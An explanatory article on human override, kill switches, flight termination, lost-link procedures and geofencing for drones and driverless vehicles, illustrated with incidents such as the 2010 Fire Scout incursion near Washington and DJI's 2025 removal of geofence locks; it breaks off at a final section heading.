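# Human override, kill switches and mission records for autonomous drones and vehicles

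## The controls and how they fit together

Autonomous drones and driverless vehicles travel without a person continuously steering them. A drone may follow a stored route past a bridge or a runway, while a driverless taxi uses sensors to choose its speed and path. Because no pilot or driver is on board to notice trouble, engineers and regulators have developed several kinds of controls. Some set, before departure, where the machine may go and who is responsible for it. Others let a person intervene or stop the machine, and a record of the trip helps investigators work out afterwards what happened.

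Regulators ask for more of these controls in sensitive places. One thing that makes a place sensitive is the presence of people who have not accepted the risk, such as children at a bus stop, as opposed to a film crew that has agreed to have a drone overhead. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) includes this distinction in its method for assessing drone flights. In the version of the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* that applied until 1 October 2026, the safety target is to give people and aircraft not involved in the operation the same level of protection that crewed aviation already offers them. A slow drone up to one metre across is in ground risk class 1 over land where the operator keeps everyone else out, class 4 over a village and class 6 over a city.

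A place is also sensitive if a drone or vehicle has little room to stop safely there. A drone above a packed stadium, for example, has nowhere harmless to land. Emergency sites are sensitive because even a stationary vehicle can be in the way. Infrastructure is sensitive if damage to it affects people elsewhere, as when a drone shuts a runway and delays passengers who were never near the airport. The CAA's method counts deaths on the ground and in the air, and leaves such disruption largely to other rules.

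### An inspection flight beside a runway

Drones can check an airport's precision approach path indicator, a row of lights beside the runway that shows a landing pilot whether the aircraft is too high or too low. Crewed aircraft have traditionally done this job. According to *Standardized Application and Practice of UAS based Navaid Lights Inspection in China* (2026), those flights occupy the airspace for a long time, are expensive and depend on the pilot's eye, and many countries now have drone systems for the work.

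Suppose the airport is Birmingham, in England. It is surrounded by a Flight Restriction Zone, where nobody may fly a drone without permission, according to the CAA's *Aerodromes, heliports and spaceports*. Birmingham Airport's *Drone safety* describes the zone as a cylinder 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) in radius, plus two 5 km rectangles extending from the ends of the runway, all reaching up to 2,000 feet.

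The flight needs a mission scope, meaning the places, conditions, times and tasks for which a vehicle has approval. For drones, the spatial part is the operational volume, which the CAA's method builds up in layers. In normal flight the drone stays in the flight volume, here a block of air around the lights. Around that is a contingency volume. A drone that enters it is in an abnormal situation, and the crew must bring it back. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land around the footprint of both volumes, where an uncontrolled drone should end its flight. Beyond the buffer is the adjacent area, where the drone might crash if it flew away out of control. This area extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at full speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. A drone capable of 25 metres per second covers 4.5 km in that time, so the 5 km minimum applies. Beside an airport,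 that distance takes in the terminal, the main roads and quite possibly the next town.

The drone's software can store the edge of the volume as a geofence, a boundary the drone must not cross. One geofence may keep the drone inside its work area while another keeps it off the runway.

Command authority is the right to give the vehicle orders that it must follow, and near an airport several parties have some authority over the flight. Article 94A in *Part 5 Operations*, a part of British air navigation law, requires permission from the air traffic control unit during the unit's operating hours. Without that permission, the operator (here the inspection company) must not cause or permit the flight, and the remote pilot must not fly it. This is only a legal control and does not give the tower a stop button.

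Identifying the operator links the machine to someone responsible for it. Drone operators in Britain must register with the CAA, as Gatwick Airport reminds people who want to fly in its zone. Remote ID lets others link a drone to its operator during the flight, through a signal that gives the drone's identity, its position and the location of its operator or take-off point. The British rules in *UAS operations in the ‘open’ and ‘specific’ categories*, as of July 2024, required some small drones to have Remote ID and a geo-awareness function, which warns the pilot of a restricted zone but leaves the pilot to act.

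If a gust pushes the drone out of its flight volume, the pilot may take over by hand. This is a human override, in which a person replaces or blocks the automated system's decision. If the drone does not respond and nears the outer edge, the crew must end the flight before it crosses. A kill switch ends motion or flight at once, whatever the automated system is doing. A flight termination system deliberately ends a flight so that the aircraft comes down inside a safe area. The CAA classes its activation as a loss of control even when the drone is still inside its permitted volume, which seems right because nobody can steer a drone once its motors have stopped.

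Containment means keeping an out-of-control drone within the area assessed for its flight. The CAA's *COR* sets out three levels of containment, though the CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) has since revised the wording. An operator who takes the numerical route must show fewer than one escape from the operational volume per 1,000 flight hours at the low and medium levels, and fewer than one per 10,000 at the high level. At the medium and high levels, no single failure may carry the drone past the ground risk buffer. An independent flight termination system or a tether can meet this requirement. Independence matters because a termination system that shares a battery or a computer with the autopilot can fail along with it. When a kill switch failed in the 2019 Goodwood accident, British guidance did not require a detailed evaluation of onboard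 safety systems, according to the *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II Safety Recommendation Document*.

After landing, the operator keeps a mission record, which consists of the stored data, video and messages that others can use to reconstruct the flight. For this flight, it would include the drone's track, the pilot's commands and the tower's permission. A reviewer could compare the track with the approved volume and look for the moment when somebody should have acted.

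### A driverless taxi and a school bus

Road vehicles have the same controls under other names. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless taxi run by Waymo was travelling along East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, when it met a school bus picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, and Texas law requires drivers to wait. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the taxi was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a human helper in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

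The taxi's mission scope is its operational design domain. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering standard known as J3016, defines this as the operating conditions the system was designed for, including geography, time of day and road features. Waymo describes its system as Level 4 on the SAE scale, meaning that within those conditions it does all the driving and reaches a safe stop without human help. A geofence marks the edge of the service area. The fleet operator has day-to-day command authority. Its functions in J3016 include placing cars in service, authorising trips and answering to police and emergency crews for cars on the road.

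The bus had outside cameras, so the record of the Austin incident did not depend on Waymo's data alone. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator had already opened an evaluation of Waymo cars passing school buses, and on 10 December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. In the Austin incident the following January, the car stopped where it should, but a person's mistaken answer then allowed it to proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

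### Driving, assisting and watching from a distance

Under the SAE definitions, the helper in Michigan was not driving the car. The definitions are based on what the standard calls the dynamic driving task: steering, braking, accelerating, and watching and responding to the road in real time. Remote driving means performing some or all of that task live from a distance, and a remote driver has authority to overrule the automated system on steering and speed. Remote assistance means giving the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, while the car continues to do all of the driving. One of the standard's own examples closely resembles the Austin exchange. A car stops for a large object in its lane, a remote assistant looks through the cameras and sees an empty bag, and the car drives on at the assistant's instruction. A wrong answer from a remote assistant can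 do as much harm as a steering error.

The distinction also determines how engineers classify the vehicle. According to a 2021 interview about the standard in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, a car that needs a remote person to drive it through a passing manoeuvre counts as Level 3, while one that receives instructions and carries out the manoeuvre itself counts as Level 4.

Passive monitoring is a third activity, and the hardest to define. J3016 has no entry under that name, but it separates monitoring the road, which means noticing things and preparing a response, from supervising, which also includes responding. An employee who watches dots move across a city map, with no duty to react at any given moment, is monitoring passively. An employee who has a stop button and a duty to press it in time is no longer monitoring passively. J3016 describes a parking feature in which the owner stands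 outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. If a dog runs into the way, the owner releases the button and the car stops. The standard counts the owner as a remote driver because the car relies on the owner to spot the dog. The British standards body's definition of remote driving (BSI, 2023) applies more generally and includes monitoring the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention".

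People can influence a car without fitting any of these roles. Under J3016, a police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a certain stop sign is not a remote driver. The officer creates a condition that the car may or may not detect, and cannot count on the car to obey.

### Two ways to wire a stop

Suppose a supervisor has a stop button linked by radio to a vehicle a kilometre away. In the simplest circuit, pressing the button sends a command that closes a relay (a switch worked by an electric coil) on the vehicle. The relay then powers a device that cuts the motor. Engineers call this "energise to trip", where a trip is a safety stop.

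The alternative needs a continuous signal to keep running. The supervisor's unit sends a short pulse, called a heartbeat, say ten times a second. The motor's current flows through a relay that a coil holds closed against a spring, and a timer called a watchdog powers the coil only while pulses keep arriving. Pressing the button stops the pulses. After half a second without a pulse, the watchdog cuts power to the coil, the spring opens the relay and the motor loses power. This arrangement is called "de-energise to trip", and process industries such as chemicals generally prefer it, according to the engineering consultancy Kenexis.

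With everything in order the two behave alike. They part company when something breaks:

| Event | Needs a signal to stop | Needs a heartbeat to run |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor presses stop, radio working | Stops | Stops |
| Radio fails | Keeps going; the button is dead | Stops after half a second |
| Vehicle's receiver loses power | Keeps going; the button is dead | Stops |
| Relay fails open | Keeps going; the button is dead | Stops |
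| Relay sticks closed | Stops for no reason | Keeps going; the button is dead |

The second row is the case of lost link, the loss of the radio connection between an uncrewed vehicle and the people controlling it. With the first circuit, the fault can go unnoticed until someone presses the button. The heartbeat circuit is fail-safe, meaning that a loss of power, signal or parts produces the safe state without any command. But no circuit is fail-safe against every fault, as the last row shows. In *Energise to trip?*, Foord and Howard give figures in which about 90 per cent of relay failures leave the circuit open and 10 per cent leave the contacts stuck together. On those figures, most relay faults stop a vehicle that has a heartbeat circuit but disable the button in the first circuit without warning. They do not rule out energise-to-trip designs, but think they are easier to get wrong.

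A heartbeat shows that the transmitter and the link are working, but not that the supervisor is awake. The parking fob gives better evidence of this, because it sends its signal only while someone is pressing the button.

### Where stopping is itself a hazard

All of this assumes that the stopped state is the safe one. In *Safety Instrumented Systems*, Lundteigen (2026) points out that safe states differ between machines: an oil platform should shut down, a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running, and an aircraft should fly on to an airport. Where no single state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that suits the most critical mode of operation.

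A multicopter, a drone held up by several rotors, has no wings to glide on. If a kill switch cuts its motors at a height of 100 metres, it falls for about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and hits the ground at some 44 metres per second, or 160 km/h. If it was moving forward at 15 metres per second, it lands about 68 metres further on. Using a kill switch on any drone is tolerable only because the ground below is kept clear, and the ground risk buffer is sized with such falls in mind. The CAA's ordinary rule makes the buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, which is 100 metres in this example. The operator of a rotary-wing drone may use a ballistic calculation to argue for a smaller one. For a fixed-wing drone, the ordinary buffer may be too small, because the drone can glide a long way with a dead engine.

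J3016 defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that a car should reach to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may pull off the road or return to a depot, but stopping in its current lane also qualifies. If a failure is so severe that the driving system can no longer steer the car to such a condition, a separate vehicle function brings it to a controlled stop in its path. The definition covers only crash risk, so a car stopped across a narrow street may meet it and still block an ambulance.

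### Missed stops and false stops

Any stop mechanism can fail to act when it is needed or act when it isn't. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, treat these as the two main types of failure in a safety system. Such systems are hard to design largely because reducing the first type of failure tends to increase the second.

With the watchdog's timer set to half a second, a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 7.5 metres after losing its signal before the power goes off, but every brief loss of signal halts it. Setting the timer to five seconds prevents most of those halts, but the vehicle then travels 75 metres before the power goes off.

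Adding equipment moves the balance too. Suppose one stop channel fails to act on 1 demand in 100 and acts falsely once a year, that repairs take a day, and that channels fail independently. Lundteigen and Rausand's formulas for false stops, together with ordinary probability for missed ones, then give:

| Arrangement | Missed stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 100 | 1 a year |
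| Two channels, either can stop | 1 in 10,000 | 2 a year |
| Two channels, both must agree | about 1 in 50 | about 1 in 180 years |
| Three channels, two must agree | about 1 in 3,400 | about 1 in 60 years |

Adding a second channel that can stop the vehicle on its own makes missed stops a hundred times rarer but doubles the number of false stops. Requiring both channels to agree has the opposite effect, making false stops rarer and missed stops more common. Two-out-of-three voting reduces both kinds of error compared with a single channel, but this result depends heavily on the assumption that the channels fail independently. If just 5 per cent of false activations come from a cause that all three channels share, the rate rises to about one false activation in 15 years. For example, a single burst of interference blocks all three heartbeat receivers if they are tuned to the same frequency.

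The main international standard for such systems classifies a false stop as a "safe failure". The textbook *Safety Instrumented Systems* says there is nothing safe about it. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of an airbag that inflates during normal driving, and a multicopter whose motors cut out above a road is no safer. They also warn that false alarms erode confidence in the safety system. A crew whose drone has dropped into the grass several times for no reason will be tempted to lengthen the timer or bypass the stop, and then the stop may be missing when they need it.

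## Lost radio links and flight termination, up to 2014

Missile and aircraft test ranges faced these problems early. A test range is an area of land or sea that a government keeps clear for flying rockets, missiles and experimental aircraft. Some of these vehicles go off course, and towns or shipping lanes may lie beyond the range's edge. The team flying a vehicle usually wants the flight to continue because it produces data, but the range is responsible for the safety of people below. Ranges therefore reserve the decision to end a flight for their own staff, and they require termination equipment that still works after the rest of the vehicle has failed.

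Each of the Space Shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters carried a command destruct system with two antennas and two receivers, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*. If the range safety officer sent the command, explosive charges would cut the motor casing open along 70 per cent of its length.

Many programmes fly from more than one range, so American ranges and government agencies agreed on common rules, known as RCC 319. NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016) mentions an edition numbered 319-14, which existed by 2014. The wording and figures given here come from the current edition, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025), so the 2014 text may differ in detail. Sweden's Esrange Space Center also applies the standard, with minor changes, according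 to SSC's *Esrange FTS Range Approval Process*.

### Who may end a flight, and where

The range has command authority over termination. Under RCC 319, range safety staff operate the termination consoles and control any keys. The organisation flying the vehicle may not trigger the system without their approval, unless the range waives the rule. When the vehicle is about to cross a boundary, the range safety officer decides whether to terminate the flight. Termination is irreversible once triggered.

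Range staff draw the boundaries before the flight. Under the standard, falling debris must not endanger protected areas even in the worst expected wind, and a terminated drone must come down in an evacuated area. The officer has to act before the drone reaches the boundary. Most ranges accept up to a quarter of a second between the command and the action on board, but the tracking equipment, the displays, the officer's reaction and the ground transmitter add to the delay. A drone flying at 100 metres per second covers 25 metres in a quarter of a second and 300 metres if the whole process takes three seconds, and the wreck travels further as it falls.

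Termination can be done without explosives. For aircraft, the standard suggests that it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the machine can no longer glide or, if it is a helicopter, descend gently on freely turning blades.

### A stop that shares nothing with the autopilot

RCC 319 does not allow any single failure to disable the termination system. Engineers usually meet this rule with two complete chains, each with its own receiver, battery, cables and connectors. They mount the chains apart and at different angles so one impact is less likely to destroy both. Passive parts such as an antenna need no duplicate. The system must also keep working when any other system on the vehicle fails, so it needs its own power.

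A drone with an autopilot may carry just one independent chain if its ordinary control link can also carry a termination command. The independent chain then takes priority, and the ordinary link must not be able to override it or make it fail.

The required reliability is at least 0.999, with 95 per cent confidence. To demonstrate this by trial alone, a manufacturer would have to trigger about 3,000 systems in a row without a failure, since 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. Under the standard, a system instead counts as meeting the requirement if it follows the design rules and passes the prescribed tests, so the figure is not a reliability measured in flight.

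Sample units go through qualification tests, which are harsher than expected flight conditions, while units intended for flight go through milder acceptance tests. An electronic part for a single flight must survive 8 cycles of heating and cooling in acceptance testing and 24 in qualification. If the manufacturer moves production or stops it for more than three years, the part must qualify again. Before the flight, engineers test the installed system from end to end. They also feed simulated faults into any fail-safe circuits to check that the circuits respond.

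These circuits use the heartbeat principle, triggering termination if a continuous tone from the ground station stops. They also do so if the battery voltage drops too far. Because a false termination destroys the aircraft, the standard allows engineers to connect two receivers so that neither acts on a lost signal while the other still has one. The organisation flying the vehicle must formally accept the remaining risk of a false termination.

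### The lost-link procedure

Bringing down an aircraft when its radio fails makes sense over an empty range. It is much harder to justify over a town, or when the aircraft costs several million dollars and the signal may return within a minute. Many drones therefore carry a stored plan for continuing without contact. The details vary, but a typical lost-link procedure has six steps:

1. Before take-off, the crew loads a plan with a starting point, heights, a route and a destination. The crew has to keep it current, because a route that is safe from one side of a mountain may run into it from the other. In an accident report from the U.S. Department of Defense, the checklist for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has the pilot update the starting point of this "emergency mission" and send it to the aircraft.
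2. The aircraft detects that it has no valid signal and starts a timer. If the signal returns in time, the timer resets and the flight continues normally.
3. When the timer runs out, the autopilot switches to the stored plan. The transponder, a radio that identifies the aircraft to air traffic control, sends a code meaning lost communications.
4. The aircraft circles or climbs to a set height while the crew tries to reconnect through a satellite or another ground station. Climbing helps because these radios often need a clear line of sight. From 1,000 metres up, the radio horizon is about 130 km away, and from 4,500 metres it is about 275 km.
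5. If nobody restores the link, the aircraft follows the stored route to its base or to a place where another station can take control.
6. It lands automatically if it can. Otherwise it circles until its fuel runs out, or a termination system brings it down over a cleared area.

### How a wrong setting defeats the procedure

All of these steps depend on people's earlier choices and on enough of the aircraft still working to carry them out. Both failed in April 2006, when a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B crashed near Nogales, Arizona. According to *Crash Course* (Merlin, 2013), a NASA book about drone accidents, the pilot had not noticed that the lost-link plan contained a height below the approved one. The pilot's console froze during the flight, as consoles in the programme had done repeatedly over the previous five months. The pilot then switched control to a second console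 without first matching the levers, and the second console's lever was in a position that shut off the fuel.

With the engine stopped, the aircraft began turning off equipment to save its battery. It turned off the satellite link, which the engine needed to restart automatically. It also turned off the transponder, so air traffic controllers could no longer see its altitude. The lost-link procedure had worked often enough before that people assumed it was working again. The crew believed that the aircraft was circling under its lost-link plan, and the controllers expected it to appear at 15,000 feet on the route it had followed in several earlier losses of contact.

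A missing plan can be just as damaging. In a later case, an MQ-9 lost its link over water while circling near a vessel. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report*, the crew had not set an emergency mission to send it back to base, and it circled for more than two hours until it ran out of fuel. Investigators wrote that the crew could have saved it by setting the emergency mission at any time before the battery gave out.

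An aircraft can also crash when its software works as designed. Air Force Special Operations Command described an MQ-9 that lost contact during its take-off run, as the pilot was correcting a drift to the left. The software was designed to continue the take-off without a pilot above 50 knots. The aircraft kept drifting, left the runway, hit a sign and burned.

### The Reaper over Afghanistan, September 2009

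An MQ-9 crashed in northern Afghanistan at about 5:30 a.m. on 13 September 2009, after a US Air Force crew lost control of it during a combat mission. The military statement in DVIDS's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009) says that the crew lost "positive control". Harwood, in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, explains this as the ability to connect to the aircraft and send it commands. An Air Force spokesman declined to speculate about the cause.

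The evidence about the aircraft's programming is limited. Christian Fighter Pilot's *US Fighter Shoots Down Friendly*, a personal blog that cites Aviation Week, says that losing contact should have put the Reaper into an emergency flight profile, which would probably have returned it to base. Instead, it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace towards Tajikistan.

The crew could stop the Reaper only if the link came back, so the Air Force sent a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) gives details from a New York Times report on leaked military documents. An F-15E's missile knocked out the drone's engine near the border. At the last minute, a controller regained the link and steered it into a mountainside. The official statement reported no civilian injuries or damage.

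The Air Force said it would convene an investigation board. No public report from that board appears to exist, so it is not known why the lost-link plan failed or whether the Air Force changed anything as a result.

### The Fire Scout near Washington, August 2010

On 2 August 2010, operators lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter about 24 feet (7 metres) long. It was flying a programmed test route near Patuxent River, Maryland, and had taken off about 75 minutes earlier, according to FlightGlobal (2010). A Navy officer quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said that it should have returned to the airfield immediately and landed. Instead, it flew 23 miles (37 km) north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

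The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on Aviation Week, gives the most specific explanation. A command apparently reached the helicopter just as it was about to begin its lost-link routine. The software then abandoned the routine, and the helicopter continued on course. Rear Admiral William Shannon called this a "software logic flaw".

Earlier testing had not exposed the flaw. SpaceWar's *Fire Scout UAV Performs Lost Comms Autonomous Recovery And Shutdown* (2003) reported that in June 2003 Northrop Grumman deliberately cut all contact with an earlier model, the RQ-8A, at the same test site, and the aircraft returned, landed and shut itself down. Cutting all contact at once does not test what happens when one last command arrives during the changeover. The MQ-8B fleet had also flown more than 1,000 hours by August 2010, but a fault that depends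 on the timing of a single message can stay hidden for that long.

The transponder signaled lost communications, and the Navy kept the Federal Aviation Administration informed. After about 20 minutes, the operators switched to another ground station, regained control and brought the helicopter back. It had come no closer than 40 miles (64 km) to the capital.

If they had failed to reconnect, the remaining choices would have been poor. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who oversaw US air defences, described them in an AFP report carried by Space Daily (2010): let the helicopter run out of fuel and hope it came down in a field, or shoot it down, preferably away from people. His options did not include a termination command. Commanders were about to send F-16s to intercept the helicopter, though Winnefeld said they were not close to opening fire.

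The Navy suspended Fire Scout flights, introduced operating restrictions that its public statement did not describe, and developed a software correction. The correction dealt with what the helicopter did after losing contact, but the radio link remained unreliable. In 2011 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, still listed the data link's reliability among the faults the Navy should correct before using the aircraft widely.

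### What engineers accepted by 2014

Breaking Defense (2011) reported that Shannon disputed part of the testers' criticism, objecting to a five-hour mission being counted as incomplete because the link had dropped out for five minutes. His position reflected a view common among drone operators by then, that contact will sometimes fail and the aircraft must be able to cope without it. But this is a reasonable defence of an unreliable link only if the lost-link routine works, and the Fire Scout's had failed a year earlier.

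The other accepted principle was that termination must not depend on the system that has failed. Over Maryland, the software that failed was also meant to bring the helicopter home. An independent receiver with its own battery and a direct connection to an engine cutoff would have given the range another way to end the flight. RCC 319 requires such equipment only when a range's safety office decides that a vehicle needs a termination system, and it does not cover combat flights such as the Reaper's. Civil regulators later set numerical containment targets that also apply outside test ranges.

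By 2014, range specialists were also discussing systems that decide on board when to end a flight. These systems do not need a radio command, but they make the decision depend on software again. The 2025 edition of RCC 319 therefore requires them to have at least two independent sources of tracking data.

The US Army lost an RQ-7 Shadow drone in another runaway flight on 31 January 2017, during a training exercise in southern Arizona. Fortune (2017) reported that a hiker found it ten days later, broken in a tree in Colorado, about 600 miles (970 km) away and far beyond its normal range of 77 miles.

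## Keeping small drones out and identifying who flies them, from 2015

On 26 January 2015, a DJI Phantom, a small consumer drone made in China, crashed on the White House grounds. Anyone could buy a drone like this in a shop and fly it the same day. No range safety officer supervised these flights, and many of the people flying knew little about airspace. The manufacturer, however, could program the drone not to fly in restricted areas.

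According to Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories*, the backlash led DJI to put no-fly zones around hospitals, government buildings and other critical places. DJI (2025) dates its first geofences to 2013, so the crash probably led it to expand an existing system. No law required the fences, and Mary Lou Smulders of Dedrone, which sells drone-detection equipment, told Commercial UAV News that she knew of no other manufacturer with them. But DJI has around 70 per cent of the world market, according to Tom's Guide's *DJI will stop restricting its drones from flying over sensitive areas*, so its software restricted where much of the public could fly.

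### How a geofence stops a drone

The drone works out its position from satellite signals, and its software compares that position with a stored map of zones. In the least restrictive zones, the pilot sees a warning but can carry on. Other zones stay locked until the pilot accepts responsibility for the flight. Fortune (2015) described this as a "self-authorize" function for people with verified accounts, and DJI accepted a mobile phone number as verification. DroneLife (2016) reported that in a restricted zone such as Washington, the app showed a warning and the drone would not fly. Anyone who believed they had permission had to email DJI. A drone that approached a restricted zone from outside automatically slowed down and hovered.

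DJI later drew three-dimensional "bow tie" zones around runways. Sensors and Systems reported that the shapes were based on the risks to aircraft approaching and departing.

A moving drone cannot stop on the line, so the software must react some distance before it:

distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) + position error

The first term is the ground the drone covers before it starts to brake, and the second is its braking distance. The third allows for the drone being closer to the line than its satellite receiver indicates. At 15 metres per second, with a delay of 1 second, braking at 5 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, the sum is 15 + 22.5 + 5, or 42.5 metres. Changing one figure at a time gives:

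| Change from the example | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| No change | 42.5 m |
| Delay of 2 seconds | 57.5 m |
| Braking at half the rate | 65 m |
| Speed of 20 m/s | 65 m |
| Position error of 30 m | 67.5 m |
| Speed of 30 m/s | 125 m |

Speed matters most because braking distance grows with the square of speed. This is speed over the ground, so a 5 metre-per-second tailwind turns the first example into the fourth. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it has to turn away instead. If it flies straight at the line and turns with the same 5 metres per second squared of sideways acceleration, it needs 45 metres for the turn, twice the braking distance of the drone that can stop.

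A fixed margin of 42.5 metres around a circular site 100 metres in radius doubles the closed area. Software can avoid most of this increase by recalculating the margin as the drone slows, since a drone moving at 1 metre per second needs only about 6 metres. These figures all assume that the drone can still brake, so the site needs a separate buffer on the ground in case the drone's motors fail and it falls.

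### Old maps, false positions and locked-out rescuers

A drone's stored map does not include airspace restrictions issued since its last update. Airport locations are fixed, but a wildfire or a presidential visit can close airspace within hours. On 24 July 2024 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the corrected notice for a temporary restriction over parts of Indianapolis at 9:26 a.m. local time, less than two hours before the restriction took effect. A drone whose app had last been online before 9:26 would not have had the correction.

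Researchers working for the FAA had radio sensors in the city at the time. ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) reports that the sensors detected two DJI drones inside one restricted area while the restriction was in force. The researchers suspected that one belonged to the police, but the other was badly placed for police work. DJI's locks were still operating in the United States then.

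The map can also be wrong from the start. DJI based its airport zones on an international template that did not always match the FAA's airspace, so the zones could block flights the FAA allowed or fail to cover areas where it prohibited flying.

The other input is the satellite position, which a pilot can block. Someone with a suitable transmitter can also imitate satellite signals and give the drone a false position, inside or outside a zone. The designer must decide what the drone does when it has no position. If it stays grounded, it is useless indoors and under bridges. If it flies, blocking the signal defeats the fence. A radio watchdog involves the same trade-off between false stops and missed stops, but here the pilot may be trying to cause a missed stop. Some pilots look for other ways around a drone's limits. AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted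 launch* reports that a man who flew a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California was sentenced to four months in jail, and that investigators found messages in which he had discussed software hacks for drone altitude limits.

DJI's flight restrictions sometimes stopped people who had good reasons to fly. DJI estimated that about half of the urban area of the United States lies within controlled airspace, where a roof inspector could need approval from the FAA and then from DJI. The FAA's automated system, LAANC, could process requests immediately, while DJI employees reviewed applications to the company around the clock. Wayne Baker, who runs DJI's work with public safety agencies, gave the example of an autistic child missing in bad weather, when rescuers had no time to explain their permissions. DroneXL (2025), which reported the interview with Baker, added that DJI had no documented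 case in which a delay had led to a death.

### The Los Angeles collision and the end of the locks

On 9 January 2025, a man drove to the top floor of a car park in Santa Monica and launched a drone to look at the damage from the Palisades Fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres towards the fire and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft with two crew on board that the government of Quebec had supplied. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the drone made a hole of about 3 by 6 inches (8 by 15 cm) in the left wing. The aircraft landed, but mechanics had to take it out of service while the fires were still burning. Repairs cost at least $65,169.

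The FAA had already banned drones from the area. Hunterbrook's *China’s DJI, World’s Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* identifies the drone as a DJI Mini and presents the collision as a sign that drones without geofences are dangerous. The collision is poor evidence for that, because DJI's locks were still in place in the United States and did not keep this drone out. Hunterbrook quotes a likely explanation, that the locks' effectiveness in temporary zones "depends heavily on real-time connectivity".

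Four days later, DJI began to remove the locks. From 13 January, an update to its flight apps replaced the company's American map with FAA data and turned the restricted zones into "Enhanced Warning Zones". The app now warns the pilot, who can ignore the warning. DJI said it had planned the change months earlier and delayed it to make sure the update worked. The timing of a similar switch to official maps in Europe supports this account, since DJI (2024) announced it in January 2024, starting in ten countries that included Germany, France and the UK.

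DJI's main argument concerns who is responsible. Adam Welsh, its head of global policy, pointed out that a Cessna does not stop its pilot from entering restricted airspace, and that in a decade no regulator had made geofencing compulsory. The FAA confirmed to Popular Science that it does not require geofencing. Welsh also said that geofencing "was never going to stop a bad actor". Defending the change separately, DJI called the system an educational tool and said that lifting the locks would spare pilots the second approval and show them the same airspace that the FAA sees.

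Brendan Schulman, who had held Welsh's post before him, publicly disagreed, citing "substantial evidence over the years" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He expected the change to most affect pilots who knew little about airspace. The Cessna comparison is weak here because a Cessna pilot has trained for months and holds a licence, while the recreational drone pilots whom ASSURE describes need only pass a short safety course. Schulman's objection also counters the remark about bad actors, because a lock does stop careless people, who are far more common than malicious ones.

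An Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University study, done while DJI's locks were still in place, compared drone flights with geofencing zones. According to AVweb, it found the zones "relatively ineffective" unless they restricted the drone's operation. Zones that only warned pilots, or that pilots could easily override, did not seem to deter people much. DJI has since moved its strictest zones into that category.

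### Did incidents increase?

The FAA collects reports of drone sightings, which allow a rough comparison. *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope* (Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues, 2019) gives monthly averages for 2016 and 2017. The later monthly averages are calculated from quarterly totals in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter* (Magill, 2026).

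| Period | DJI zones in the US | Sightings a month |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Locks | 147 |
| January to September 2017 | Locks | 188 |
| October to December 2019 | Locks | 127 |
| April to June 2025 | Warnings | 206 |
| July to September 2025 | Warnings | 177 |
| October to December 2025 | Warnings | 101 |
| January to March 2026 | Warnings | 107 |
| April to June 2026 | Warnings | 200 |

Drone sightings rise in warm weather, so a fair comparison uses the same season of each year. Sightings in the last quarter of 2025 were about 20 per cent lower than in the last quarter of 2019. They averaged 146 a month over the year to June 2026, almost the same as in 2016, although the 2016 count covers reports from pilots and later counts also include reports near airports from the public and the police.

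The reports show no jump after the locks were removed, but their number depends on public alertness as well as on how many drones are flying, and some reports are never confirmed. In June 2026, a JetBlue crew reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the approach to New York's Kennedy airport, but an inspection found no damage to the aircraft. A report from Newark three days earlier also went unconfirmed. A better test would compare each quarter of 2025 with the same quarter of 2024 and count only drone flights that investigators had confirmed.

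DJI said there was "no evidence of increased risk" in Europe after the change there, but gave no figures. ASSURE predicted more incursions into airports, prisons and temporary zones. That was also an opinion, because its researchers had finished collecting data before DJI removed the locks in the United States. Drones were already entering restricted airspace before the change, and the researchers' sensors had recorded one flying from a fast-food restaurant over a federal prison in Terre Haute, Indiana.

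### What Remote ID broadcasts

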